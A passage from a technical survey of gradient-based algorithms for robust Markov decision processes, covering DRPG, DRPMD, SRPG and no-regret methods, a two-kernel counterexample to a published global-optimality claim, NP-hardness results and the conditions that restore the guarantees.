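| Gradient descent-ascent, simultaneous steps | 1.64 |
| Gradient descent-ascent, alternating steps | about 1 |
| Extra-gradient steps | 0.61 |
| Quadratic terms with moving anchors | 0.32 |
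| Average of the first 100 simultaneous steps | 0.26 |

### What smoothness alone can guarantee

General theoretical guarantees depend on the shape of f in each variable. If f is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, extra-gradient steps and averaging both have guarantees. In 2020, Tianyi Lin, Chi Jin and Michael Jordan studied smooth f that is not convex for the minimising player. They proved that gradient descent-ascent in which the minimising player takes smaller steps reaches an ε-stationary point in on the order of ε^(−2) steps if f is strongly concave for the adversary, meaning that it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola. If f is merely concave, their bound rises to ε^(−6). Both results guarantee only stationary points, where the policy may be far from the best one.

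Without convexity or concavity, the problem is much harder. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding an approximate local solution of a smooth constrained minimax problem is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which no fast algorithm is known. They also showed that any method that uses only function values and gradients can need exponentially many of them. The theorem does not apply directly to robust MDPs, because its construction uses constraints that link the two players' choices, while in a robust MDP each player has its own constraint set. But it does rule out a general method that assumes only smoothness.

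A robust MDP belongs to this hardest class. The cost in the machine example is a concave function of the probability of a hasty action, so J is not convex in the policy. The clique example showed that J is not concave in the kernel either. Lin and colleagues warn that gradient descent-ascent may therefore oscillate or diverge.

If the squared-distance penalty on the adversary outweighs J's curvature in the kernel, the adversary's problem becomes strongly concave and the ε^(−2) result applies, although the general constants then confine the adversary to very small changes. Without such a penalty, a robust MDP still has one advantage over the general class, because J satisfies gradient dominance in the policy for any fixed kernel, and in the kernel for any fixed policy if the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular. The methods below try to exploit this property.

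### A double loop with a shrinking tolerance

In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed Double-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (DRPG), which is projected subgradient descent with an inexact inner solution. Step t has two parts:

1. Find a kernel pₜ whose cost J(πₜ, pₜ) is within εₜ of the worst-case cost Φ(πₜ).
2. Move the policy to the nearest valid policy to πₜ − α∇J(πₜ, pₜ), where ∇ is the gradient in the policy and α is the step size.

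The tolerance εₜ must shrink by a factor of at least γ at every step. A rough kernel is enough early on, when the policy is poor anyway. Later, errors in the inner problem could make the policy cycle, which Wang and colleagues note can also happen in robust versions of policy iteration.

The schedule suits an inner loop of robust Bellman sweeps, since each sweep also reduces the error by a factor of γ. Even if the inner loop starts from scratch at every policy step, it needs only about one more sweep than at the previous step. The schedule is a poor fit for projected gradient ascent, whose bound is proportional to 1/εₜ². With γ = 0.9, this bound rises by 23 per cent with every policy step and is about 2 × 10¹⁸ times its initial value after 200 steps.

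The policy update requires J to be Lipschitz and smooth in the policy, which makes Φ weakly convex. The set of kernels only has to be compact (closed and bounded), as long as an algorithm can solve the inner problem. Wang and colleagues claim that some policy in the run comes within ε of the global optimum after a number of policy steps of order ε^(−4), with α proportional to 1/√T for a run of T steps. Kitamura and colleagues refute this theorem. Even if it held, the bound would be too large for practical use. For ten states, four actions, D = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 5 × 10³² steps with α = 1/√T, and about 10³⁰ with the best constant in front of 1/√T.

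The published rule for choosing the final policy also needs a correction. DRPG returns the policy with the lowest recorded cost J(πₜ, pₜ), but with a loose tolerance this can be far below the policy's worst-case cost. Suppose the initial policy in the home-state problem always takes the first action, and ε₀ = 5, which the theorem permits for runs of 25 steps or more. The policy's worst-case cost is 4.74, so every kernel meets the tolerance, including the one where the first action leads to the good state. If the inner loop returns that kernel, the recorded cost is zero and DRPG returns the initial policy, although no policy has a higher worst-case cost. Recomputing the worst-case costs accurately before choosing avoids this.

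### Mirror descent on the policy

The 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues keeps the double loop and the shrinking tolerance but changes the policy step. Double-Loop Robust Policy Mirror Descent (DRPMD) chooses, in every state, the action probabilities π that minimise

αₜ Σ π(a) q(s, a) + B(π, πₜ),

where q comes from the kernel pₜ and B measures the distance from the current probabilities. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as B, the solution is

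πₜ₊₁(a | s) proportional to πₜ(a | s) × exp(−αₜ q(s, a)).

The update lowers the probability of high-cost actions and needs no projection. The visit frequency d(s) cancels out, as it does in transition mirror ascent for the kernel, so infrequent visits to a state don't slow the policy's change there. Apart from the inner problem, each step requires little computation beyond the action values.

For policies stored as tables of probabilities, the claimed number of steps is of order ε^(−1) for any compact set, or log(1/ε) for an s-rectangular set with an exact inner solution. In the example above, where the DRPG bound was at least 10³⁰, the ε^(−1) bound is about 21,000 steps. The argument does not use the smoothness of J, but it requires the step size to grow at every step by a factor of at least D/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example. After about 150 steps, the step size would exceed the largest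 number that standard computer arithmetic can store.

Steps of that size can keep the policy from converging to an optimum at a kink. Suppose the agent at home takes the first action with probability 0.7, α₀ = 1 and the step size grows tenfold at each update, the smallest growth that the theorem allows for γ = 0.9. The adversary makes the first action lead to the bad state. The two action values then differ by 0.9, and the update lowers the probability to 0.49. The second action is now slightly more likely, so the adversary switches arrangements, and the next update raises the probability of the first action to 0.9999. After that, the policy alternates between always taking one action and always taking the other, each with a worst-case cost of about 4.74. The best policy in the run has a cost of 2.43, against an optimum of 2.37, and no later policy improves on it, so neither claimed rate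 can hold for every s-rectangular set. A fixed step size of 1 doesn't converge either, because the policy alternates between 0.7 and 0.49, so the steps have to shrink for the policy to converge to the coin toss.

Large steps are less of a concern for sa-rectangular sets, which always have a deterministic optimal policy. Wang and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Li, Lan and Zhao with a linear rate in that setting.

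DRPMD also has a version for softmax policies, in which

π(a | s) is proportional to exp(θ(s, a))

and the parameters θ can take any values. The policy step is then ordinary gradient descent on θ, with no constraints to enforce. J is Lipschitz in θ with constant √2/(1 − γ)² and smooth with constant 8/(1 − γ)³, so neither constant depends on the number of actions. With γ = 0.9, the prescribed step size is 1/8,000.

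Wang and colleagues claim that the softmax version comes within 16D²S/[(1 − γ)⁵U²t] of the global optimum after t steps. U is the lowest probability that the policies in certain ordinary policy-gradient runs ever give to the best action, so nobody knows it in advance. In the ten-state example, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 only after at least 16 billion steps, even if U is 1.

### A single loop with two anchors

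Lin and colleagues object to the cost of solving the inner problem again and again. Their Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient (SRPG) applies the anchor remedy to robust MDPs. It works with

χ = J(π, p) + (r₁/2)|π − π̄|² − (r₂/2)|p − p̄|²

and repeats three operations:

1. Take one projected gradient step down on χ in the policy.
2. Take one projected gradient step up on χ in the kernel, using the new policy.
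3. Move the anchor π̄ a fraction β of the way towards π, and the anchor p̄ a fraction μ of the way towards p.

The weights r₁ and r₂ must be large enough to make χ convex in the policy and concave in the kernel. If they have to exceed the general smoothness constants, they will be very large. The analysis requires J to be jointly smooth and the uncertainty set to be convex and s-rectangular.

SRPG returns an anchor π̄ drawn at random from the run because the analysis guarantees that the anchor is stationary for Φ to order ε, and stationarity for Φ is the property that matters for robustness. The guarantee for π is weaker. A pair (π, p) is ε-game-stationary if each player's gradient, after allowing for the constraints, has length at most ε. This guarantees only that π is within about √ε of being stationary for Φ. With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01.

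Lin and colleagues claim that SRPG takes on the order of ε^(−4) steps to come within ε of the globally best policy, the same order claimed for DRPG. But each SRPG step needs only one projection of the policy and one of the kernel. They estimate that DRPG needs on the order of ε^(−6) kernel projections if it uses projected gradient ascent with a constant tolerance of ε. The gap would be smaller if DRPG's inner loop used Bellman sweeps, since the number of sweeps grows only with log(1/ε). The global claim for SRPG also relies on the gradient-dominance result for Φ from the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, so it needs the same scrutiny.

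### No-regret play

*Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) treats training as a repeated game. In each round, the policy player picks a policy, then the environment player sees it and picks a kernel. A player's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. If both players' average regrets shrink towards zero, the policies taken together become robust.

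In the main version, the policy player uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. It picks the policy that minimises

J(π, p₁) + … + J(π, pₜ₋₁) − σₜ · π,

where σₜ is a vector of fresh random noise that keeps it from getting stuck in one local minimum. The environment player best-responds with the kernel that maximises J(πₜ, p). Projected gradient descent or ascent solves both problems, so the losses must be smooth enough for fixed step sizes to be safe.

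Guha claims an error of order T^(−1/2) after T rounds, plus an error that shrinks at the same rate with the number of gradient steps per round. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε^(−2) rounds of ε^(−2) gradient steps each. Later rounds also take more computation, because the policy's objective includes every earlier kernel. Each policy gradient in round t requires solving t − 1 sets of equations for the values and visit frequencies, so the total number of sets solved is of order ε^(−6).

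Guha's guarantee applies to the average cost of all the policies in the run against one fixed kernel, which is weaker than guaranteeing that any one of them is robust. In the home-state problem, J is linear in x for each kernel, so minimising the perturbed sum always gives a deterministic policy. The environment player sees the chosen action and makes it lead to the bad state. Over many rounds, the policy player picks the two actions about equally often, so the average cost is about 2.37 whichever action leads to the bad state. This matches the best possible value, but each policy on its own has a worst-case cost of 4.74, the highest in the problem. A user could draw one of the run's policies at random and keep it, provided that the environment could not react to the draw.

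Guha assumes only that the uncertainty set is convex, and claims that projected gradient ascent then finds the environment's best response. The network with a linked pair and a triangle is a counterexample, because its set is convex but gradient ascent can stop before reaching the worst case. The claim is more plausible for rectangular sets.

Two variants aim for better rates. In the first, if changing the kernel barely alters the difference in cost between two policies, the policy player can add a guess at its next loss, using its last loss as the guess. The environment player must also move more steadily, so it responds to the sum of all past losses instead of only the current one. The second variant penalises the squared length of the policy vector, which can speed up the gradient steps within each round.

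The table sets the four designs side by side. All the rates are the authors' own claims.

| Method | Work per step | Assumptions about J and the set | Claimed number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRPG | one inner solution, one policy projection | J smooth in the policy; compact set | ε^(−4) |
| DRPMD, policy as a table | one inner solution, one mirror step | compact set; s-rectangular for the faster rate | ε^(−1), or log(1/ε) |
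| DRPMD, softmax | one inner solution, one gradient step | J smooth in θ; compact set | ε^(−1) |
| SRPG | one policy projection, one kernel projection | J jointly smooth; convex s-rectangular set | ε^(−4) |
| No-regret play | one optimisation run for each player | J smooth in each variable; convex set | ε^(−2) rounds |

### Tests on small problems

In 2023 Wang and colleagues tested DRPG on Garnet problems, which are MDPs with randomly generated transitions. They generated 50 problems for each of three sizes with sa-rectangular sets and two sizes with s-rectangular sets. They computed the optimal cost with robust value iteration, which repeats robust Bellman updates that also optimise the policy. The gap between DRPG's cost and this optimum fell to nearly zero over 200 iterations, and the 5th and 95th percentile curves showed the same pattern.

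These results are much better than the bound of 10³⁰ steps or more would suggest. They show that DRPG often finds the optimum in small random problems, but not that it always does, since random problems may rarely contain the structures that make it get stuck. The experiment also gives no reason to prefer DRPG to robust value iteration in problems of this size, because value iteration had already solved all of them.

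A second test used a small inventory problem with eight states, three actions and γ = 0.95. The adversary controlled an exponentially tilted kernel with two features. DRPG reached a much lower worst-case cost than a policy gradient method that ignored the uncertainty, at both step sizes tried. But the costs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the result is weak evidence about managing real stock.

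Lin and colleagues compared SRPG with DRPG on eight Garnet tasks with γ = 0.95. Four had five states and six actions, and four had ten states and five actions. They ran both methods from ten starting points on each task, with the same total number of policy and kernel updates for each method, either 500 or 1,000. SRPG converged faster in all eight tasks, while DRPG sometimes oscillated.

The set-up favoured SRPG in two ways. DRPG's inner loop used projected gradient ascent, with up to 200 updates for each policy step. If it used all 200, a budget of 1,000 updates would allow only about five policy steps. The tuning was also uneven, since the listed parameter values give 225 combinations for SRPG and nine for DRPG. A fairer test would give DRPG a faster inner solver, such as Bellman sweeps, and compare running times.

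SRPG's step sizes in these tests, between 0.01 and 0.1, are also hard to reconcile with its theory. For six actions and γ = 0.95, the general smoothness constant in the policy is 91,200, and the costs of up to 5 in these tasks would raise it further. With r₁ that large, any step size above about 0.00002 would make the policy overshoot its anchor by more at each step, until the probabilities reached their limits. The tests therefore support the algorithm with much weaker quadratic terms than the general constants would require.

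The last comparison used larger inventory problems, with 200 to 500 states and 20 to 50 actions, and used few parameters for both the policy and the kernel. Lin and colleagues ran DRPG for 15,000 updates, then measured how long SRPG took to reach the same cost. SRPG was faster in all seven problems, by factors of 2.4 to 15.3. Running time is a better measure than the number of updates, and these problems are closer in size to those where gradient methods might be useful. But SRPG only had to match DRPG's final cost, so the result does not show how close either method came to the best policy.

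## Do gradient methods reach the best worst-case policy?

Gradient methods reach an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, as long as every state has a positive starting probability. In 2023 Wang and colleagues claimed the same for robust MDPs with any compact uncertainty set, and later papers built on the claim. In 2026 Kitamura and colleagues refuted it with an example with three states and two transition kernels. Gradient methods are still guaranteed to reach the best worst-case policy for several useful families of uncertainty sets. For some other families, no efficient method can guarantee this unless P = NP, which most researchers believe is false.

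### Why stationary policies are optimal in an ordinary MDP

The cost J is not convex in the policy, so a stationary policy could in principle be the best only among its neighbours. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, rules this out when there is a single kernel. For any two policies π and π′,

J(π) − J(π′) = [1/(1 − γ)] Σ d′(s) π′(a | s) [v(s) − q(s, a)],

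where the sum runs over states and actions, v and q are the values of π, and d′ gives the visit frequencies of π′. The square bracket is the saving from taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards. To derive the lemma, let the agent follow π′ for t steps and then switch to π. Postponing the switch by one step changes the expected cost by the average saving in the states that π′ reaches at that time, discounted by γᵗ. Adding up these changes over all t turns π into π′.

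Now let π′ be an optimal policy π*, and suppose that π is worse. The left side is then positive, so some action in some state s has a positive saving. Raising that action's probability lowers J at a rate proportional to d(s), which measures how often π visits s. Because the agent sometimes starts in s, d(s) is positive, so π is not a stationary point of J.

The argument also gives a bound. Let G(π) be the largest first-order saving available from a move towards any other policy:

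G(π) = max over π′ of (π − π′) · ∇J(π).

This equals a sum of the best savings in each state, weighted by d(s)/(1 − γ). The lemma bounds the gap to the optimum by the same sum with the optimal policy's frequencies d*(s) as weights. Since d*(s)/d(s) is at most D/(1 − γ),

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ [D/(1 − γ)] G(π).

This property is gradient dominance in the policy. The corresponding property for the kernel makes gradient ascent on the kernel work for convex rectangular sets. With ten equally likely starting states and γ = 0.9, the constant is at most 100, so a policy with G = 0.001 is within 0.1 of the optimum.

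### The claim and the step that fails

For a robust MDP, Wang and colleagues stated a similar bound on the worst-case cost Φ:

Φ(π) − Φ(π*) ≤ [ D√(SA)/(1 − γ) + L/(2ℓ) ] × |∇M(π)|,

where M is the Moreau envelope of Φ, and L and ℓ are the Lipschitz and smoothness constants of J in the policy. They required a starting distribution that covers all states and a compact set of kernels, but no rectangularity. Projected subgradient descent makes the envelope's gradient as small as desired in a number of steps of order ε^(−4), so the bound would bring DRPG within ε of the best policy at that rate.

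The mistake is in the bound on the optimality gap of the proximal point π̂, the nearly stationary policy close to π. The proof bounds this gap by a positive constant times −Σ ξ(s, a), where ξ is a subgradient of Φ at π̂. Each entry of a policy gradient is a visit count times an action value, and neither can be negative when costs are non-negative. Since ξ is an average of such gradients, −Σ ξ(s, a) is never positive. The optimality gap is never negative, so the bound can hold only if π̂ is already optimal.

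A 2025 paper by Kitamura and a different group of co-authors reached the same conclusion through a different mistake. Ordinary gradient dominance holds for each worst kernel separately, so a policy with a gap to the optimum always has a direction of improvement against that kernel. But a subgradient of Φ can be an average of gradients for several worst kernels. The 2025 proof assumed that the smallest possible saving over the separate gradients equals the smallest over their averages. This fails even for two numbers, since −1 and 1 are both nonzero but their average is zero. Kitamura and colleagues report that an erratum to the 2025 paper acknowledged the errors in both proofs. The erratum did not settle whether the claim was false.

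### A counterexample with two kernels

The counterexample has two normal states, s₁ and s₂, and a costly state where each visit costs 1. There are no other costs. All transitions are deterministic, and the second kernel is the first with s₁ and s₂ swapped.

| State | Action | Next state, kernel 1 | Next state, kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
| s₁ | a₂ | costly | s₁ |
| s₂ | a₁ | s₁ | s₂ |
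| s₂ | a₂ | s₂ | costly |
| costly | either | s₂ | s₁ |

The agent starts in s₁ or s₂ with probability 0.45 each and in the costly state with probability 0.1. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy that always takes a₁ never returns to the costly state under either kernel. This policy is optimal because its cost is 0.1, which no policy can avoid.

Under kernel 1, the policy that always chooses a₂ keeps an agent in s₂ there at zero cost and sends an agent in s₁ through the costly state once before it settles in s₂. The policy's cost is 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.505. Kernel 2 gives the same cost with s₁ and s₂ swapped, so both kernels are worst kernels for this policy.

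To see why this policy is a local minimum, let the agent take a₁ with a small probability x in s₁ and y in s₂. Under kernel 1, taking a₁ in s₁ postpones the visit to the costly state by one step, which saves 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The agent makes only 0.45 discounted visits to s₁, so the slope in x is −0.04. Taking a₁ in s₂ is much worse, because it moves the agent from its free resting place back to s₁, from where a₂ leads to the costly state. That adds 0.81 per visit, and the agent makes 9.045 discounted visits to s₂, so the slope in y is +7.33. To first order, the two costs change by

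−0.04x + 7.33y under kernel 1, and 7.33x − 0.04y under kernel 2.

The worst-case cost changes by the larger of these amounts, which is at least their average, 3.64(x + y). Any small move away from always taking a₂ therefore raises Φ, even though another policy has a fifth of the cost. Each kernel on its own has a direction of improvement, as ordinary gradient dominance requires, but the directions conflict. Taking a₁ more often in s₁ lowers the cost under kernel 1 but raises it sharply under kernel 2. Since G is zero at this policy and the gap is 0.405, no finite constant satisfies the dominance inequality.

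If projected subgradient descent with step size η first uses the gradient for kernel 1, x rises by 0.02η and y stays at zero. Kernel 2 is then the worst, so the next step returns x to zero and raises y by about 0.02η. This cycle repeats forever. Kitamura and colleagues prove that for small enough η, no probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value.

Many randomized starting policies also lead to the suboptimal deterministic policy. Kernel 1 is the worst whenever x < y, and a gradient step on it raises x and lowers y. Kernel 2 is the worst when x > y, and a step on it does the reverse. Small steps therefore bring the two probabilities together and then move them along the line x = y. On that line the worst-case cost rises from 0.505 to a peak of about 1.94 near x = 0.47, and then falls to 0.1 at x = 1. A run that starts with both probabilities at 0.4 ends at always taking a₂.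 A run that starts with both at 0.5 is just past the peak and reaches the optimum, which suggests trying several starting policies when the uncertainty set is a list.

Giving the adversary more choices can remove the trap. If it can choose the kernel separately in each state, it can make a₂ lead to the costly state from both s₁ and s₂. Always taking a₂ then has a worst-case cost of 4.79, and taking a₁ slightly more often in either state lowers it. If the adversary can only mix the two kernels in the same proportion in every state, the worst-case cost of always taking a₂ is 3.17, which is still high enough that small moves towards a₁ reduce it. The best policy is the same in all three problems, but a gradient method that starts from always taking a₂ finds it only in the two with more powerful adversaries.

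### Why computable subgradients do not help

Kitamura and colleagues show that even a better algorithm could not efficiently escape such traps for every finite list of kernels. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a robust MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

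Each clause becomes one kernel, which sends the agent from the start to a state for that clause. There the agent picks one of the clause's three variables, moves to that variable's state, and declares the variable true or false. If the declaration satisfies the clause, the agent incurs no further cost. Otherwise it incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. Because the policy depends only on the current state, the agent must make the same declaration at a variable's state, or randomise in the same way, whichever clause led there.

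If an assignment satisfies every clause, a policy that follows it has a worst-case cost of zero. If none does, take any policy and round its declarations to the more likely answer. Some clause then has three failed alternatives, so under that clause's kernel each alternative fails with probability at least one half. The worst-case cost is at least

0.5γ³/(1 − γ),

or 3.645 when γ = 0.9. An algorithm that always came closer than this to the optimum could tell the two cases apart and so solve 3-SAT. The highest cost in the construction is 7.29, so even an error of nearly half the whole range is out of reach for a fast algorithm unless P = NP.

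This differs from the older result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, which concerns the difficulty of computing Φ for a single policy. With a finite list of kernels, we can compute Φ by trying each one, and finding the gradient for the worst kernel takes little extra work, so each step of subgradient descent is fast. If the number of steps were polynomial in the size of the problem, as the 2023 theorem stated, the whole run would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. So the difficulty has to be in the number of steps. A starting distribution that covers all states does not change this, because giving every state a small starting probability changes the costs so little that the two cases can still be told apart.

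In a second construction, the kernels form an sa-rectangular set, which causes no difficulty by itself, but the adversary also picks one of a finite list of cost functions. Each cost function makes one clause's state especially expensive, so an adversary that picks it will send the agent to that state. The choice of cost function thus restores the coupling that rectangularity had removed, and finding a policy within γ²/[2(2 − γ)] of the best, about 0.37 at γ = 0.9, is again NP-hard. The problem remains NP-hard for convex uncertainty sets, because replacing the lists of kernels and costs with all their averages makes the set convex without changing any policy's worst-case cost.

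The second result matters for robust constrained MDPs, in which a policy must keep several quantities, such as energy use and collisions, below fixed limits under every kernel. Each quantity has its own cost function, which gives this combination. Kitamura and colleagues show that even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard.

### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

The counterexample fails because two worst kernels call for conflicting changes. Kitamura and colleagues identify two conditions that exclude such conflicts. Both proofs start from the observation that, if p is a worst kernel for π,

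Φ(π) − Φ(π*) ≤ J(π, p) − J(π*, p).

The first terms on each side are equal, and Φ(π*) is at least J(π*, p) by definition, so the gap in the robust problem is at most the gap in the ordinary MDP with kernel p. The performance difference lemma applies to that MDP.

The first condition is that every policy has exactly one worst kernel. If the costs are known, Φ then has a single gradient at π, which is the gradient of an ordinary MDP, so the usual gradient dominance result applies. If the costs are uncertain, several cost functions can tie for the worst. They share the same kernel, and therefore the same visit frequencies, and J is linear in the costs, so an average of their gradients is the gradient of an ordinary MDP with the averaged costs. The same result then applies. In both cases the dominance constant is the usual one, at most 1/[(1 − γ) × the smallest starting probability].

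This covers two kinds of problem that dynamic programming does not generally handle:

- *Penalised adversaries.* A penalty large enough to make the worst kernel unique restores the guarantee for the penalised cost, even if the set of kernels is not rectangular.
- *Uncertain costs with a known kernel.* The set of cost functions can have any compact shape. This family includes convex MDPs, where the objective is a convex function of the visit frequencies, as when an agent should imitate an expert's behaviour or explore all states evenly. Any such function is a maximum of linear functions, and each linear function acts as a cost function.

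The second condition is the existence of a robust action-value function. One of the worst kernels for π must have action values q(s, a) at least as high as those of every other worst kernel, at every state and action. If π is not optimal, the lemma gives an action that lowers the expected cost even under this kernel. When every state has a positive starting probability, all the worst kernels give the same state values v(s), so the same action lowers the cost at least as much under each of them. Shifting π towards that action therefore gives a negative directional derivative under every worst kernel. The same holds for any average of their gradients, so π cannot be stationary.

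An sa-rectangular set meets this condition because the adversary can choose the most harmful next-state distribution for every state-action pair independently, including pairs that the policy never uses. Transitions at unused pairs do not affect the policy's cost, so a kernel with less harmful transitions there can still be a worst kernel, but it makes switching to an unused action look better than it is. The kernel that is most harmful at every pair reflects the cost of switching realistically. In an r-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the most harmful version of each shared factor, and because the weights on the factors are non-negative, this again raises every action value together. Kitamura and colleagues note that dominance was not previously known for r-rectangular sets.

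The counterexample meets neither condition. It has two worst kernels at the trap, and a₂ has a higher action value under kernel 1 in s₁ but under kernel 2 in s₂.

Under either condition, the ε^(−4) rate holds again for projected subgradient descent. The bound is as impractical as the one in the refuted theorem, and it is unknown whether the rate can be improved. The new theorem is useful because it rules out traps like the one above.

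### The s-rectangular case

Kitamura and colleagues list s-rectangular sets as an open problem. Dynamic programming efficiently solves problems with these sets, but such problems can violate both conditions. In the home-state example, both arrangements of the actions are worst at the coin toss, and neither has the higher action value for both actions. Kitamura and colleagues work out a very similar two-state problem in full and show that subgradient dominance still holds there, with a constant of 1. They conjecture that it holds for every s-rectangular set.

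The following argument, which is not in the paper, supports the conjecture by showing that the averaging step from the faulty 2025 proof is valid for these sets. Suppose the starting distribution covers all states and a policy π has two worst kernels, p₁ and p₂, in a convex s-rectangular set.

1. A kernel is worst for π exactly when it attains the maximum in the robust Bellman operator in every state. All worst kernels therefore give the same values v(s). For a fixed v, the quantity that the adversary maximises in a state is linear in the transitions, so mixing the transitions of p₁ and p₂ in any proportion, even a different one in each state, gives another worst kernel.
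2. Let n₁(s) and n₂(s) be the expected discounted visits to s under the two kernels. To average the two gradients with weights α and 1 − α, build a kernel p̄ that mixes the transitions out of each state s in the proportion αn₁(s) to (1 − α)n₂(s).
3. The discounted flow out of each state under p̄ is then the weighted average of the two original flows. It follows that the visits under p̄ are αn₁(s) + (1 − α)n₂(s).
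4. Each entry of a policy gradient is the number of visits times the action value, and with v fixed the action value is linear in the transitions. The gradient for p̄ is therefore exactly the weighted average of the gradients for p₁ and p₂.

So every subgradient of Φ is the ordinary policy gradient for a single worst kernel. If π is stationary for Φ, it is also stationary in the ordinary MDP with that kernel, and therefore optimal against it. No other policy can then have a lower worst-case cost. The same steps give the dominance inequality with the same constant as in an ordinary MDP. These results also hold for s-rectangular sets that are not convex, because adding all averages within each state leaves Φ unchanged. In the home-state example, the kernel p̄ at the coin toss sends each action to the bad state half the time, so neither action is better against it.

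The first step of the argument fails for the list of two kernels. At the trap, s₁ has a value of 0.9 under kernel 1 and 0 under kernel 2, and the set contains no mixtures of the two. The s-rectangular case should count as open until specialists have checked the argument, which has not been peer reviewed.

### What is left of the published algorithms

The counterexample satisfies every assumption of the 2023 theorem, so DRPG no longer has a guarantee for arbitrary compact sets. It still approaches stationary policies, and its other results also stand, including Wang and colleagues' analysis of gradient ascent on the kernel, which has a separate proof. For sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets, the new dominance theorem supplies the missing part of the proof. The tests of DRPG on small random problems used only rectangular sets, so they did not cover the kind of set for which the claim is false.

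The theorem for DRPMD in the 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues claims a rate of ε^(−1) for any compact set. Its proof starts from an inequality about mirror descent steps instead of the faulty bound, so it needs a separate check, but the two-kernel example still contradicts the theorem. In one run, the initial policy always takes a₂, the distance between policies is squared Euclidean distance, and the inner problem is solved exactly. The first update, with step size α₀, raises the probability of a₁ in one state by 0.045α₀. The adversary then switches kernels, and the next step, which the theorem requires to be about 32 times as large, cancels that change and raises the probability of a₁ in the other state. As the steps grow, the policy ends up alternating between taking a₁ only in s₁ and taking it only in s₂, with a worst-case cost of 3.21 each time. No policy in this run costs less than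 0.505. A run with Kullback–Leibler divergence, α₀ = 1 and an initial probability of 0.1 for a₁ in both states ends in the same alternation.

The softmax version takes small fixed steps, so it does not alternate in this way. From the same starting point, it moves along the line x = y towards always taking a₂. Its bound depends on an unknown quantity U, the lowest probability of the best action at any point during certain runs. Either U shrinks to zero here and the bound guarantees nothing, or the theorem is false.

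SRPG is in a better position. Lin and colleagues took the 2023 bound over to show that the anchors approach the global optimum, so that proof no longer works. But they restrict the method to convex s-rectangular sets and prove separately that some pair (π, p) in the run is ε-game-stationary after a number of steps of order ε^(−4). For these sets J satisfies gradient dominance in both variables, with constants that can be called C₁ for the policy and C₂ for the kernel:

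J(π, p) − min over π′ of J(π′, p) ≤ C₁ε,

max over p′ of J(π, p′) − J(π, p) ≤ C₂ε.

Adding the two lines cancels J(π, p). The remaining maximum is Φ(π), and the remaining minimum is at most Φ(π*), because the cost of any policy under one kernel is at most its worst-case cost. Hence

Φ(π) − Φ(π*) ≤ (C₁ + C₂)ε.

If the stationarity theorem is correct, some policy in an SRPG run is therefore close to globally optimal at the claimed rate, even without the faulty bound. This result applies to the current policies π, but SRPG returns a randomly drawn anchor. A user could compute Φ for policies along the run and keep the best one.

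The same step does not work for DRPG on a list of kernels. It requires a single kernel against which the policy is stationary, but at the trap the policy can be improved against each of the two kernels.

Guha's no-regret method also has a gap here, because the sum of costs that its policy player minimises need not satisfy gradient dominance. In the counterexample, the sum of the two costs has a strict local minimum at the policy that always takes a₂, where the slopes in x and y are both +7.29. Random perturbations smaller than these slopes do not remove the minimum.

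### Why mirror descent works for sa-rectangular sets

The mirror descent method of Li, Lan and Zhao (2022) keeps its linear convergence rate for sa-rectangular sets. According to Wang and colleagues, the method requires the exact robust action values at every update, and its analysis appears hard to extend to s-rectangular sets.

Under sa-rectangularity, the worst distribution for a pair (s, a) depends on the values of the next states but not on how often the policy takes a. Suppose an update shifts probability in every state towards actions with lower robust action values. The adversary cannot respond within that step by changing which actions are dangerous, so applying the new policy's robust Bellman operator once does not raise the value of any state. Repeated applications never raise the values either, and they converge to the new policy's worst-case values. Therefore, no update makes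 the policy worse in any state, however large the step. With an unlimited step size, the method becomes robust policy iteration, which picks the best action in every state and multiplies the largest error by at most γ per update.

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary's best choice in a state depends on the policy's probabilities there. Shifting a lot of probability away from the currently dangerous action can make another action the dangerous one, as happens in the home-state example when DRPMD overshoots the coin-toss policy. Subgradient descent limits this problem by taking small steps, but its convergence rate is slower.

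The table gives the resulting status of each global guarantee, assuming that every state has a positive starting probability.

| Uncertainty set | Method | Steps to come within ε | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel (ordinary MDP) | Policy gradient | ε^(−1) | Proved |
| sa-rectangular | Mirror descent of Li, Lan and Zhao | log(1/ε) | Unaffected by the refutation |
| Contamination set | Smoothed gradient descent of Wang and Zou | ε^(−3) | Unaffected by the refutation |
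| sa- or r-rectangular | Projected subgradient descent | ε^(−4) | Proved in 2026 |
| Penalised adversary with a unique worst kernel | Projected subgradient descent | ε^(−4) | Proved in 2026 |
| Known kernel, uncertain costs | Projected subgradient descent | ε^(−4) | Proved in 2026 |
| s-rectangular | Projected subgradient descent, DRPG | ε^(−4) | Open, conjectured true; supported by the averaging argument |
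| Convex s-rectangular | SRPG | ε^(−4) | Published proof fails; follows for the current policies if the stationarity theorem holds |
| s-rectangular | DRPMD, policy as a table | log(1/ε) | False for the prescribed growing steps |
| Finite list of kernels | DRPG; DRPMD, policy as a table | ε^(−4); ε^(−1) | False; NP-hard for any method |
| sa-rectangular kernels with a finite list of costs | Any | None known | NP-hard |

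## What can be proved for continuous states, linear dynamics and sampled data?

The guarantees for rectangular sets assume finitely many states and exact gradients, and neither assumption holds for a robot. Proofs exist for continuous states, but each assumes some other structure instead: linear dynamics, a short list of simulators, differentiable equations of motion, or a learned model with reliable error bars.

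### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

In the linear-quadratic problem the state s, the action a and the adversary's disturbance w are vectors, and the next state is

s′ = As + Ba + Cw.

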